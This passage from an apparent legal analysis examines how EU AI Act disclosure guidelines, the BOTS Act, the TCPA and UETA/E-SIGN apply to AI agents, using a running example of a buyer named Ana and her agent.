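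Barata Mir (2025), in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*, a paper for the technology trade group CCIA, proposed that Article 50(1) not cover exchanges that do not happen in real time or that include "additional human interactions." That reading could have excluded the whole negotiation between the agent and the seller, because hours may pass between the agent's message and the seller's reply. The Commission agrees that direct interaction is typically close to real time, but it lists email as a possible channel and gives an email from an AI agent as an example of something to label.

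### When the use of AI is obvious

Providers can omit the notice if the use of AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect." This standard comes from EU consumer law, where it describes the average consumer. A provider has to identify the people likely to encounter the system, including those it was not designed for, and then consider how much an average member of that audience would notice.

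The Commission reads the exception narrowly. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) emphasizes that there must be "almost no doubt left" that the other party is a machine. A coding assistant available only to professional developers passes this test, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. A chatbot on a shop's help page fails because customers may think a human wrote the replies. The exception also does not apply when the audience includes children, older people or others for whom the use of AI is less obvious, which rules out most products for the general public.

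Like the American perception tests, this exception could weaken the duty as people get used to chatbots. Barata Mir called it a "dynamic standard" that changes with technology and digital literacy. He suggested that a very fast and thorough answer clearly points to AI, but that clue is unreliable because a provider can make the system wait before it replies. The Commission responds that people who know chatbots exist may not recognize one when they meet it. This is sensible, although a court could still decide that people have become better at recognizing them.

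If the exception does not apply, people must receive a clear notice by the first interaction. "You are interacting with an AI system" is enough in most cases, but calling the program an "assistant" or displaying a banner that says "services on this website use AI" is not. The Commission also rejects a disclosure made only in the terms of service, although Barata Mir thought that a disclosure there could work. Companion chatbots and systems that give financial, legal or health advice will probably have to repeat the notice. Any system must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks.

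### How much human review is enough?

The Commission requires disclosure for AI-generated messages unless humans have "properly reviewed and sent" them and are the "main interlocutors," meaning the people with whom the recipient is actually dealing. It adds that the "mere possibility" of human review is not enough to avoid this duty. For example, a company must still disclose the AI if an employee has access to a chatbot's conversations but never opens them.

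This test applies to each output separately. If employees wrote some of an account's posts, the account might stay below California's automation threshold, but in the EU the chatbot's own posts would still need a notice.

The Commission does not define "properly," but another part of the same guidelines offers one possible standard. Article 50(4) requires whoever publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest to label it, unless it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. For this exemption, the Commission expects reviewers to have relevant knowledge and at least check the facts. Cursory approval does not count, and the exemption lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the review. DLA Piper adds that reviewers need enough time and the authority to reject the text.

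That standard seems too strict for everyday messages. An employee who confirms a shop's opening hours should not have to follow an editor's procedures. Fact-checking is central to the rule on published text because that rule protects readers from unreliable information, whereas Article 50(1) protects people from believing that a human is there when none is.

In Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, two lawyers at the firm Stibbe also compare the duty with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts important decisions made solely by automated means, and it still applies if a human merely endorses the machine's decision. By analogy, they argue, an employee must assess the AI's suggestion and decide for herself, not just copy and paste it. They concede that the analogy is imperfect, because Article 22 concerns who determines a decision, while Article 50(1) concerns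 whom a person is talking to.

This difference matters when employees copy and paste AI drafts. If an employee reads a customer's question, sees that the draft answers it correctly and sends it unchanged, the customer has dealt with a human who understood her. The problem arises when nobody reads the question. A reasonable test would be whether the employee read both the question and the draft, could have changed the reply and accepted it as their own. Someone who approves 200 replies an hour has 18 seconds for each, which may be enough for a question about opening hours but probably not for a long complaint about a faulty boiler.

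The duty is also awkward to enforce, because the provider builds the tool while another company's employees do the reviewing. A careful provider could attach the notice by default, remove it only when an employee opens a draft and sends it, and offer no way to approve several drafts at once. If an employer then told its staff to send drafts without reading them, Article 50(1) would not bind the employer, although consumer law might. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a missing AI disclosure could be a misleading omission.

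### What an agent has to disclose

The AI Act never mentions AI agents. The European Commission covers them in paragraph 31 of the guidelines, which it expanded considerably after consulting the public on a first version in May 2026. The table compares the final text with that first version, the *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*.

| Issue | Draft of May 2026 | Guidelines of July 2026 |
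|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Those "designed to interact" with people | Those "capable of interacting" with people |
| What the agent discloses | That it is AI | That it is AI, and for whom it is acting |
| If the provider cannot predict contact with humans | Disclosure wherever contact is "likely" | Disclosure wherever contact is "reasonably likely" |
| If someone asks about its nature | Providers "encouraged" to ensure disclosure | Providers "must" ensure disclosure |
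| AI output that a human checks | No specific test | No notice if humans "properly reviewed and sent" it |

The most important addition requires an agent to name its principal, the human or company it acts for. The Commission justifies this by citing the need for transparency about the "delegation of authority" and for accountability for what agents do. A customer who gets a call from an agent would learn that the caller is a machine and which company it acts for.

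"Reasonably likely" is arguably a slightly lower threshold than "likely," but the practical difference is small. Under either version, a provider that cannot predict whom its agent will meet has to prepare it to meet humans. The final text adds that providers must build this into the agent's architecture as well as its instructions. This makes sense because a language model does not follow every instruction, so some recipients will not get the notice if it depends on instructions alone. Separate software could add it to each first message automatically.

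The duty still applies when messages pass through another machine. If Ana's agent negotiates with a shop's agent, and the shop's agent then consults the owner, the provider of Ana's agent has to account for that human contact.

Agents should also disclose that they are AI to the people who instruct them, at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorization. Ana may find this tiresome, since she chose the agent and knows what it is. Reed Smith expects companies to struggle to comply without annoying their customers. But a well-timed reminder can be useful, for example when the agent is about to spend her money based on another AI system's answer.

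### Ana's messages to the seller

Of the 100 messages sent from Ana's marketplace account in the earlier example, she wrote 20, approved 30 that the agent had drafted, and never saw the other 50. The European test is clearer here than SB 1001. The 20 need no notice because Ana wrote them. The agent must disclose that it is an AI to everyone who receives one of the 50.

The 30 messages Ana approved probably need no notice if she read them properly, but the wording leaves some doubt. The Commission refers to outputs that humans have "reviewed and sent," and Ana may only have tapped a button that let the agent send them. Her approval caused the messages to go out, so it would be odd if the result depended on whether she or the agent pressed "send." The case is harder if she approved one message in a conversation and the agent wrote nine without her. The seller is then mainly talking to the agent,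 so even the message she approved may need a notice.

The seller already knows Ana's name because the messages come from her account. If the agent identified only its principal, it would make the confusion worse, since he would still think Ana was writing. The agent would have to tell him something like "I am an AI agent writing for Ana."

Ana has no duty under Article 50(1) because she is not the provider. The Act does impose some duties on deployers, the people and organizations that use AI systems, such as labeling deepfakes (realistic but fake images, audio or video). But Article 2(10) exempts humans who use AI for a "purely personal, non-professional activity," such as buying a bicycle for themselves. If Ana regularly resold bicycles for profit, she would lose this exemption and have to label a deepfake of a bicycle in her advertisements. The duty to reveal the agent would still fall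 only on its provider.

The exemption for personal use does not apply to the provider. The Commission gives the example of a family Christmas card with AI-generated pictures. The sender does not have to label them, but the company that supplied the software still has to mark them in a machine-readable way. Likewise, the company that provides Ana's agent has to build in the disclosure even though its customer is a private individual.

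This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, if Ana deletes the notice from each message, she breaks no duty under Article 50(1), and the provider can argue that it designed the agent properly. Second, she might assemble her own agent from free components. The Commission exempts the suppliers of such components, but it treats an organization that builds a chatbot for its own use as a provider. By the same logic, Ana might become a provider, and Article 2(10) exempts individuals only from a deployer's duties. But authorities seem unlikely to pursue her.

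The disclosure does not settle whether Ana is bound by the agent's $200 offer, because Article 50 has no rule on when an AI agent's actions legally count as a person's. But it might prevent the dispute, since a seller who knows that a program made the offer can ask Ana to confirm it before he turns other buyers away.

### The privacy cost of naming the principal

A human buyer can write to a seller from an anonymous address without giving a name. Read literally, paragraph 31 takes this option away from anyone who uses an agent. This matters little to someone buying a bicycle, but much more to someone who wants an agent to ask clinics about addiction treatment, or to a tenant who wants one to find out whether her landlord's conduct is legal. Either person could ask anonymously by telephone.

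California's bot law does not require anyone to reveal who owns a bot. Lamo and Calo's worry about anonymity applies more strongly to paragraph 31, which requires identification.

The Commission does not specify how precisely an agent has to identify its principal. On a marketplace, "an AI agent acting for the owner of this account" might be enough. The GDPR supports requiring little detail, because it requires companies to use no more personal data than they need. But a username does little to help a seller enforce a deal unless the marketplace can trace the account to its owner.

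Chan suggests a compromise in which the provider attaches its own identifier and a pseudonymous tag for the user. A platform that detected abuse could report the tag to the provider, which could then stop the user. The platform would not need to learn who the user was. Chan leaves open whether any users, possibly commercial ones, should have to be identified by name.

Limiting the duty to commercial principals would preserve most of its value. People who get a call from an agent have good reason to want to know which company is calling, while a shop rarely needs a customer's name before a sale. An agent could still name the wrong principal, so its claim needs to be verifiable. The Commission points to the EU's digital identity wallets as one way for agents to prove whom they represent.

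### Guidelines that go further than the Act

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Critics argue that the Commission has used them to add rules that the legislature did not adopt. In a Conventus Law commentary on the May draft, the law firm Bird & Bird wrote that the duty had expanded from cases where human contact is certain to cases where it is plausible. The firm also reported that the Commission had considered adding rules on agents to a recent package of amendments to the Act but decided against it. William Fry, an Irish law firm, describes the same shift but presents it as filling a gap in the Act.

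The Stibbe lawyers in Lexgo object to the word "capable" in the final text. Article 50(1) covers systems "intended" to interact with people, and a system may be capable of many things that nobody intended. The two terms differ less in practice than they appear to, because a company that advertises an agent for booking tables and answering email clearly intends it to deal with humans. The change mainly affects products such as an agent built to tidy spreadsheets that also has access to the user's email.

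The duty to name the principal is much harder to find in the Act. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. Before the guidelines appeared, Chan concluded that Article 50 does not require providers to show whose AI system produced something. The Commission's best support is the part of the Act's preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 132*, which gives "impersonation or deception" as the risks to prevent. An agent that conceals whom it works for may well deceive people, but a recital helps to explain a law's articles and cannot add a duty to them. A provider fined because its agent disclosed that it was AI but not whom it acted for would have a strong case for challenging the fine.

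Few providers may want to test this, because fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small companies, whichever is lower). Bird & Bird expects national authorities to follow the guidelines closely even though they are not binding. Providers can still choose their own adequate measures as long as they take the guidelines into account, according to the European Commission's page introducing its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

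### Enforcement and national guidance

No authority appears to have published a decision or fine under Article 50(1). National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, are responsible for most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both an AI system and the general-purpose model behind it, as OpenAI does with its own agents. In August 2026, Reed Smith reported that most scrutiny of synthetic content was coming from consumer and data protection authorities, and that the market surveillance authorities had yet to begin enforcing Article 50. The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI had no grace period for existing systems, although their providers had until December 2, 2026, to start marking AI-generated content.

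National regulators still offer little guidance on agents. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, summarizes the new guidelines in *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*. The summary repeats the four conditions and confirms that agents can be covered, but it does not mention naming the principal. A provider that relied only on this summary would build an agent that discloses that it is AI but not whom it acts for. *Transparency obligations*, an overview of Article 50 by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, predates the final guidelines.

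Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to a market surveillance authority. The bicycle seller could complain too, but he would first have to find out that Ana had not written the messages.

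## Ticket-buying software and robocalls: laws that regulate the conduct

A law can prohibit conduct regardless of whether a human or a machine engages in it. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, does this for tickets, despite its name. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) contains two broadly similar rules for phone calls, one based on the voice the recipient hears and the other on the equipment that dials the number. The voice rule has lasted much better than the equipment rule.

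### What the BOTS Act forbids

The word "bots" appears only in the Act's title. Under the U.S. Code's *Unfair and deceptive acts and practices relating to circumvention of ticket access*, the Act prohibits "any person" from getting around security measures or other technical controls on a website or online service. The ban covers controls that the ticket seller uses to enforce posted purchase limits or "to maintain the integrity of posted online ticket purchasing order rules."

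A second rule bars anyone from reselling a ticket obtained in this way if they took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. Both rules apply only to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. Security researchers may test a ticket seller's defenses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state officials enforce the Act.

In January 2021, the FTC (2021) announced settlements in the first cases, which involved conventional bots. Three New York brokers had allegedly bought more than 150,000 tickets using software that searched for tickets and reserved them. The brokers used hundreds of fictitious accounts and credit cards to hide that a few businesses were doing the buying. The Justice Department added that the bots got past tests designed to keep out nonhuman visitors.

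The penalties were $16 million for Concert Specials, $11.2 million for Just In Time Tickets and $4.4 million for Cartisim. None of the brokers could pay in full, so together they paid about $3.7 million. The government treated the brokers themselves as having circumvented Ticketmaster's controls, and it did not need a rule attributing a bot's acts to its owner.

### A broker that used people

These settlements left open whether a broker could violate the Act without using a bot. The FTC brought no further cases until 2025, when the president directed it by executive order to enforce the Act rigorously. The agency then threatened to sue Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, but the broker sued the agency first.

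Key Investment Group's *Complaint* (2025) says that the company's employees buy tickets by hand. They use a browser with many tabs open, each logged in to a different Ticketmaster account and sometimes using a different internet address. Many of the accounts are under pseudonyms. When Ticketmaster texts a verification code to an account's phone number, a device that holds many SIM cards receives it, and an employee types it in. The employee then waits in the online queue, often for hours.

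Some of the law's history supported this position. The company quoted a Senate report that described the problem as scalpers using software to get around purchase limits, and a 2017 FTC blog post that said it was "no coincidence" that the law was called the BOTS Act.

The FTC sued in August 2025, alleging that the company had bought at least 379,776 tickets in just over a year and resold some of them for about $64 million. For one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six tickets, it allegedly bought 273 tickets through 49 accounts. That averages fewer than six per account, so every account could have stayed within the limit while the company bought about 45 times that many tickets. For a Bruce Springsteen concert with a limit of four, it allegedly bought 1,530 tickets through 277 accounts, an average of more than five each. This is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that employees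 cannot buy more tickets per account than Ticketmaster allows.

Key Investment Group's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that the FTC's case failed because it did not allege any use of bots. Chief Judge George Russell disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). He relied on the words "any person" and held that a statute's title cannot limit its plain meaning. He added that the harm could come from bots, from the humans who write their code, or from "individuals who work in concert to recreate what bots otherwise accomplish." Two senators, including one who had drafted the Act, filed a brief supporting this reading.

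Judge Russell has not yet decided whether the company circumvented anything. The company says Ticketmaster knew about its accounts, linked them and sent it a single weekly check for the tickets it resold on Ticketmaster's site. The judge replied that whether the Act applies does not depend on how vigorously a seller enforces its policies. That seems right, but the Act requires the seller to use the control to enforce its ticket limits, so proof that Ticketmaster had waived those limits for favored brokers could matter.

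In June 2026 the same judge reversed an earlier decision and dismissed the company's own lawsuit. Koenig (2026) reports in *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case* that the judge expected the company to raise its constitutional arguments in the FTC's case instead.

### Ana's two tickets

Suppose the concert Ana wants to attend has a limit of six tickets per person, and her agent buys two using her account and card. The agent hasn't evaded the limit, and it doesn't matter that software made the purchase.

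The answer is less certain if the agent solves a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish humans from computers. The seller could argue that the puzzle helps enforce its limits by keeping out software that opens many accounts. On a literal reading, Ana's agent has then circumvented a control even though she bought only two tickets, because the Act doesn't require the buyer to exceed the limit. She would probably not face a penalty, which requires actual knowledge of the violation or circumstances from which a court can infer it. The agent could avoid the problem by stopping and asking Ana to solve the puzzle.

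The phrase "purchasing order rules" is also unclear. It may refer to the order in which customers reach the front of the queue, or to any rule about placing an order. On the second reading, a seller could post a rule against automated purchases and use a CAPTCHA to enforce it. The Act would then depend on whether a human or a machine bought the ticket, which its drafters otherwise managed to avoid. (A website's power to exclude shopping agents under other laws is at issue in Amazon's case against Perplexity.)

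### A broker with 500 agents

Suppose a broker runs 500 AI agents, each with its own account, invented name and card number. Each agent buys four tickets to a concert with a four-ticket limit, so the broker ends up with 2,000 tickets. Key Investment Group allegedly did much the same with employees, and after Judge Russell's ruling, a broker gains no legal advantage by choosing humans over software or vice versa.

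A broker could give a language model almost the same instructions it gives human buyers. In a July 2026 case, the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) accuses Elite Events, a Georgia broker, of recruiting human buyers known as "pullers." The FTC says there were hundreds, many based abroad. One of the owners allegedly emailed more than fifty employees and agents, telling them to "buy all we can" for a Tate McRae concert and to use a new account, card number and email address if they had already bought tickets to it.

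Some of the pullers' accounts were in their real names. Ticketmaster's policy at the time required each account to belong to a unique individual, which these accounts arguably did. The FTC says the pullers were buying for one business, so the business exceeded the limit. Elite settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court had to decide whether the FTC was right.

The result should be different if 500 fans each send an agent to buy two tickets through their own accounts. The agents buy 1,000 tickets, but nobody exceeds the limit, even if one company runs all the agents, because the limit applies to each buyer rather than each program. A seller might still block hundreds of simultaneous visits from the same internet addresses. If the company disguised the addresses to get through, it might be circumventing a control, even though every customer was within the limit.

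The settlement with Elite is much stricter than the Act. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) bars the owners from using "any automated software" at any point while buying a ticket, and from asking anyone else to buy one for them. They could not use an agent like Ana's even to get two seats for themselves. A flat ban is easier to police than a rule about circumvention, and it makes sense for people accused of evading limits at more than 2,400 events, but it would be a poor rule for everyone else. The order imposes a penalty of $10,758,000, of which Elite has to pay only $300,000 unless its owners lied about their finances.

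### The seller writes the limits

A law about conduct can reach people its drafters were not worried about. Key Investment Group says that, in the FTC's view, anyone who buys tickets through more than one account breaks the law. If so, the law could cover a father who uses his own account and his wife's to get six seats together at a concert with a limit of four. Judge Russell has neither adopted this reading nor ruled it out. Prosecutors would probably ignore the father, but he would have to rely on their good sense because the text would not protect him.

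The seller also determines much of what the Act prohibits, since it chooses the limits and the controls. Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, has used this point to defend itself in a lawsuit by the FTC and seven states. They accuse Ticketmaster of letting brokers exceed its limits and profiting when the brokers resold the tickets. Houghton (2026) reports in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* that a federal judge refused in September 2026 to dismiss the case.

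In its formal answer the next month, Live Nation argued that a seller with no limits and no defenses against bots would face no liability. *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act* (Houghton, 2026) reports the company's warning that the FTC's approach could push sellers to abandon their limits. Live Nation is right about the text of the Act, because without a posted limit or rule, a control has nothing to protect. The warning is less convincing, because ticket sellers do not always choose the limits themselves. According to the purchase agreement of AXS, a rival of Ticketmaster, AXS's clients often set them, and artists who want their fans to get seats would have reason to object if the limits disappeared.

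Prosecutors have used the Act against bots despite its broad wording. In October 2026, the Justice Department sued REPS & Company, a California broker. The complaint alleges that the company used both bots and thousands of accounts, according to *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes* (Alston, 2026).

### "An artificial or prerecorded voice"

The TCPA forbids anyone to call a mobile phone using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the prior express consent of the person called, except in an emergency. A similar rule with more exceptions protects home phones. Unlike the BOTS Act, the TCPA lets recipients sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful or knowing, so courts have interpreted its wording in detail.

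When Congress wrote the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), it was thinking of tape recordings and crude speech synthesizers. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary. On February 8, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which interprets the TCPA, ruled that the word "artificial" in the law covers voices generated by current AI technology. The FCC also concluded that the text allows no exception for systems that claim to be the equivalent of a live agent.

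The ruling required no new definition of AI, because a voice is artificial if no human being is speaking. It doesn't matter how natural the voice sounds or how well the software follows the conversation. The perception tests in the disclosure laws instead depend on what a reasonable person believes, which a better imitation can change.

Suppose Ana's agent calls the bicycle seller's mobile in a synthetic voice. Ana needs his consent, even though the agent is harmless. The FCC has said since 1992 that people who knowingly give out their phone number have in effect agreed to calls on it, unless they say otherwise. If the seller put his number in the advertisement, Ana has a good defense. If the agent found the number somewhere else online, she may owe him $500. Telling him that the caller is an AI would not help her, because the rule requires consent.

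Ana could argue that the company behind the agent made the call. The FCC ruled on a similar question in 2015, involving two apps that sent text invitations. Glide was the sender of its invitations because it contacted people in a user's address book with little involvement by the user. With TextMe, the user was the sender because they chose the recipients and pressed a button to invite them. By the same reasoning, Ana makes the call if she tells the agent to phone this seller. The company is more likely to count as the caller if the agent decides on its own to phone forty others.

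Because the voice rule depends only on how a call sounds, it can also cover calls that a human being fully controls. Someone who cannot speak, for example, may type each sentence and have a device read it aloud in an artificial voice. In August 2024 the FCC proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use such technology.

### Soundboard calls

Soundboard software was a test case for the rule before AI was. A call-center worker listens to the customer and responds by clicking on recorded clips, such as a greeting, an answer to a common question or a laugh. The customer hears only recordings, but a human chooses each one in real time.

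The FTC has its own rule against sales calls that deliver a "prerecorded message" without the recipient's written agreement. In 2009 its staff told a soundboard company that the rule did not apply, because a live human was holding a two-way conversation with the customer. The staff reversed this advice in November 2016. They had received complaints that callers did not respond properly to what people said, and evidence that some workers were handling several calls at once. They also concluded that their earlier advice did not fit the rule's wording, since a clip is a prerecorded message no matter who selects it.

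The Soundboard Association, an industry group, challenged the new letter, arguing that a worker who handles one call at a time is having an ordinary conversation. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case 2–1 without deciding who was right, because the staff letter was not a final FTC decision.

A federal court in Oklahoma reached the same result under the TCPA in *Braver v. NorthStar* (2019), holding that soundboard calls use a prerecorded voice. The FCC's consumer bureau agreed in December 2020.

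The European Commission's test for chatbots might well lead to the opposite result, because a careful soundboard worker reviews each message and is the person the customer is really dealing with. The difference makes sense because the American rule is meant instead to protect people from unwanted calls that are cheap to make in large numbers. Soundboards make calls cheaper when one worker can handle several at once, but this reason for restricting them is weak when each worker handles only one call at a time.

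The American test is easier to apply because nobody has to decide whether the worker paid enough attention, and a recording of the call may be enough to prove the violation. AI voices reduce this advantage, because a recipient who cannot tell that the voice is synthetic may never learn that she has a claim.

### The autodialer definition

The TCPA also restricts calls to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system," or autodialer, even if a human does the talking. The statute defines an autodialer as equipment with the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator," and to dial them. In 1991 some telemarketers dialed numbers at random or in sequence, which could tie up all of a business's lines at once. Telemarketers later switched to calling lists of likely customers, which the definition did not clearly cover.

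The FCC tried to keep up with new dialing technology by reading the definition of an autodialer broadly. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit set aside one such reading, which would have covered every smartphone.

The dispute reached the US Supreme Court in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid had never had a Facebook account, but Facebook texted him warnings about attempts to log in to one. Its system sent these texts to stored numbers linked to accounts. The Court ruled unanimously for Facebook, holding that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator either to store numbers or to produce them. Duguid had argued that storing and dialing numbers was enough, a reading that would again have covered ordinary smartphones.

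Duguid had suggested that smartphones might not count as autodialers because they need human intervention to make a call. The Court answered that every device needs some human intervention, and it declined to decide "how much automation is too much." California's bot law requires that decision because its definition of a bot depends on whether "substantially all" of an account's posts are automated.

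The table applies the TCPA's two rules to calls and texts that reach a mobile phone without consent.

| What happens | Voice rule applies? | Autodialer rule applies? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee calls people on a customer list and speaks to them | No | No |
| An employee calls the same people and plays recorded clips | Yes | No |
| An AI agent calls them in a synthetic voice | Yes | No |
| An AI agent sends them texts | No | No |
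| Software dials random numbers and connects them to an employee | No | Yes |

In *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that a text message has no "voice." Partly for that reason, an AI agent can text thousands of people on a list without triggering either the autodialer rule or the rule on artificial and recorded voices, although separate limits on telemarketing may apply. The autodialer definition became less effective because telemarketers could stop using the technique it described and still make the same unwanted calls. A caller who wants to talk to people without paying humans to do it cannot easily stop using artificial and recorded voices.

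### Courts no longer have to follow the FCC

In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA does not bind federal trial courts in private lawsuits. Judges must give it appropriate respect but decide for themselves what the statute means. The FCC's rulings on AI voices and soundboards are therefore less secure than when it issued them.

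Courts have already departed from the FCC on other points. In January 2025, before *McLaughlin*, the Eleventh Circuit struck down a rule that would have required people to consent separately to each company that wanted to call them. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* that spoken consent is enough for a prerecorded sales call, although the FCC's rules require written consent. Trial courts disagree about whether a text is a "telephone call" under the provision that lets people on the do-not-call list sue.

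In the two appeals court cases, the FCC had added conditions to the word "consent" that the judges could not find in the statute. Its rulings on voices stay closer to the text, since a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense and a stored clip is prerecorded. The TCPA refers to a prerecorded "voice," and the voice in each soundboard clip is a recording. This weakens an argument a soundboard company could still make, that only pieces of the conversation were recorded in advance.

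## Contracts made by software: the "electronic agent"

The laws on tickets and robocalls mostly concern whether someone broke a rule, but a court that enforces a contract has to know whose promise it is enforcing. Legislatures therefore had to address machines once shops began to take orders without staff. Since 1999, American statutes have used the term "electronic agent" for a program that deals with other people on someone's behalf. The definition was written many years before language models and still fits them fairly well, though the rules on mistakes fit them much less well.

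### The two statutes

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) in 1999 as a model for state legislatures to adopt. Gabriel (2000) counted 23 states that had adopted it by December 2000, and every state except New York has now done so. New York has its own law on electronic signatures, but the law firm Proskauer points out that it does not mention electronic agents, so a New York court might rely on federal law instead.

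UETA gives electronic records and signatures the same effect as paper ones if both parties have agreed to deal electronically. Many older laws assumed that people used paper, and a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found more than 2,500 state laws just on keeping canceled checks. UETA leaves the rest of contract law unchanged, and its drafters stressed that it is "NOT a general contracting statute."

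Congress passed the E-SIGN Act in June 2000 to do much the same for interstate and foreign commerce. E-SIGN allows states that adopt UETA to apply it instead of E-SIGN's main provisions.

### What counts as an electronic agent

UETA defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses "independently" to start an action or to answer electronic records or performances. At least "in part," this has to happen "without review or action by an individual."

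The definition does not mention intelligence, so it covers both an online bookshop's checkout page and a language model that negotiates the price of a bicycle. The drafters regarded any such program as a tool of its user, as agency law does.

UETA's definition of "person" lists individuals separately from corporations, so the review has to come from a human being. UETA therefore doesn't have the loophole for companies that California's bot law has.

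UETA does not specify when human review or action must be absent. Someone wrote and switched on every program, so there has always been human action at some stage. E-SIGN's version of the definition, in the U.S. Code, resolves this by adding "at the time of the action or response." Ana's instructions to her agent in the morning therefore do not count as review of a message it sends in the afternoon.

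### Whose contract is it?

Section 14 of UETA allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. It also allows an electronic agent and a human to form one. Without this section, a buyer could argue that no human on her side intended anything when the deal was made. The drafters answered that the intention comes from "the programing and use of the machine." Legislatures have often adopted Section 14 almost word for word, as the Massachusetts Legislature did in *Automated transactions; contracts*.

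Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person," which anyone may prove in any way. The text alone is circular because it does not explain when a program's act is a person's act. The drafters' comment adds that a person's actions include those of her electronic agent. In its example, a person programs a computer to reorder goods when stock runs low, and the order is her act, just as if she or an authorized employee had typed it.

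E-SIGN's rule is more qualified: nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, "so long as" the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." Congress did not define "legally attributable." A newsletter by the software company TinyFish reports that a Senate committee left the matter to existing common-law principles. The clearest statement that users are bound by what their machines do is therefore in UETA's comments, which judges often follow but are not part of the statute's operative text.

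Under these rules, if Ana's agent offered $200 for the bicycle in a message she never read and the seller accepted, the offer was probably hers. Section 14 gives the example of a human who knows or should know that his action will make an electronic agent complete the deal. The seller does not fit this example, because he thinks he is writing to Ana, but the word "including" shows that the section is not limited to it. Ana would probably be bound even if she had told the agent not to go above $150, because the seller had no way of knowing about that limit.

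### Why the definition has lasted

Ana saw the concert seats and the price before she approved the purchase. One could argue that this review meant her agent was not an electronic agent for that purchase. But the agent found the seats and filled in the form without review, and the definition covers programs that act independently "in part," so one could also argue that it was.

Whether the program was an electronic agent hardly matters here, because its order is attributable to Ana if it was, and she approved the order herself if it wasn't. The purchase is an "automated transaction" either way, because that term covers deals in which only one side is automated, and no human reviews orders at the ticket seller's checkout.

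UETA's definition of "electronic agent" has caused little trouble, mainly because a court can usually decide a case without determining how much a human contributed, such as whether someone read an order carefully or just tapped a button. California's bot law and the EU's disclosure rule both depend on the human's contribution, and a small difference in it can decide whether someone has broken the law.

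Another explanation, from TinyFish, is that the software of the period did exactly what somebody had specified. If a warehouse's computer ordered 500 bolts, the instruction to order them was in the code, so nobody needed a theory of attribution. Both explanations are plausible, but the second no longer applies when a program chooses the seller, the product and the terms.

Whether a person reviews the agent's messages does matter when the other party makes a mistake. Suppose the bicycle seller means to accept $200 but types "$20," and Ana's agent replies "Agreed" without her review. Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo an error he made in dealing with another person's electronic agent if the agent gave him no chance to prevent or correct it. The seller can therefore cancel if he tells Ana promptly, returns any payment and has not benefited from it. If Ana had read his message and replied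 herself, he would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. He will not know that he has the stronger right unless somebody tells him about the agent.

### One hundred mugs instead of ten

Section 10 is much less helpful when the agent makes the error. Suppose Ana wants 10 mugs at $15 each, but an online shop receives an order for 100. Her bill is $1,500 instead of the $150 she expected. The legal result depends on how the quantity changed from 10 to 100.

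| What went wrong | Rule that applies | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana typed 100 on the shop's site, which gave her no chance to correct it | Section 10(2) | She can cancel if she acts promptly and returns the mugs unused |
| Ana typed 100 and then confirmed it on a second screen | Law of mistake | She is probably bound |
| Ana told her agent to buy 10, and it ordered 100 | Law of mistake | She is probably bound, unless the shop should have noticed |
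| Ana told her agent to buy 100 by mistake, and it did | Probably the law of mistake | She is probably bound, unless the shop should have noticed |
| Ana's order said 10, but the shop's software recorded 100 | Ordinary rules on offer and acceptance | She does not owe for 100 |

In the third row, the statute's wording doesn't cover the error, because it applies to one "made by the individual" and the agent made this one. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws confirms this in a comment, where it calls an electronic agent's own error a "system error" and leaves it to the law of mistake. An exception applies if the parties agreed on a security procedure. If the shop had promised to text customers a code before accepting any order above 20 items but failed to, Ana could cancel under section 10(1), provided she had followed the procedure herself.

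The fourth row is less clear because Ana did make the error. But she made it in dealing with her own agent, and section 10(2) covers only errors in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person."

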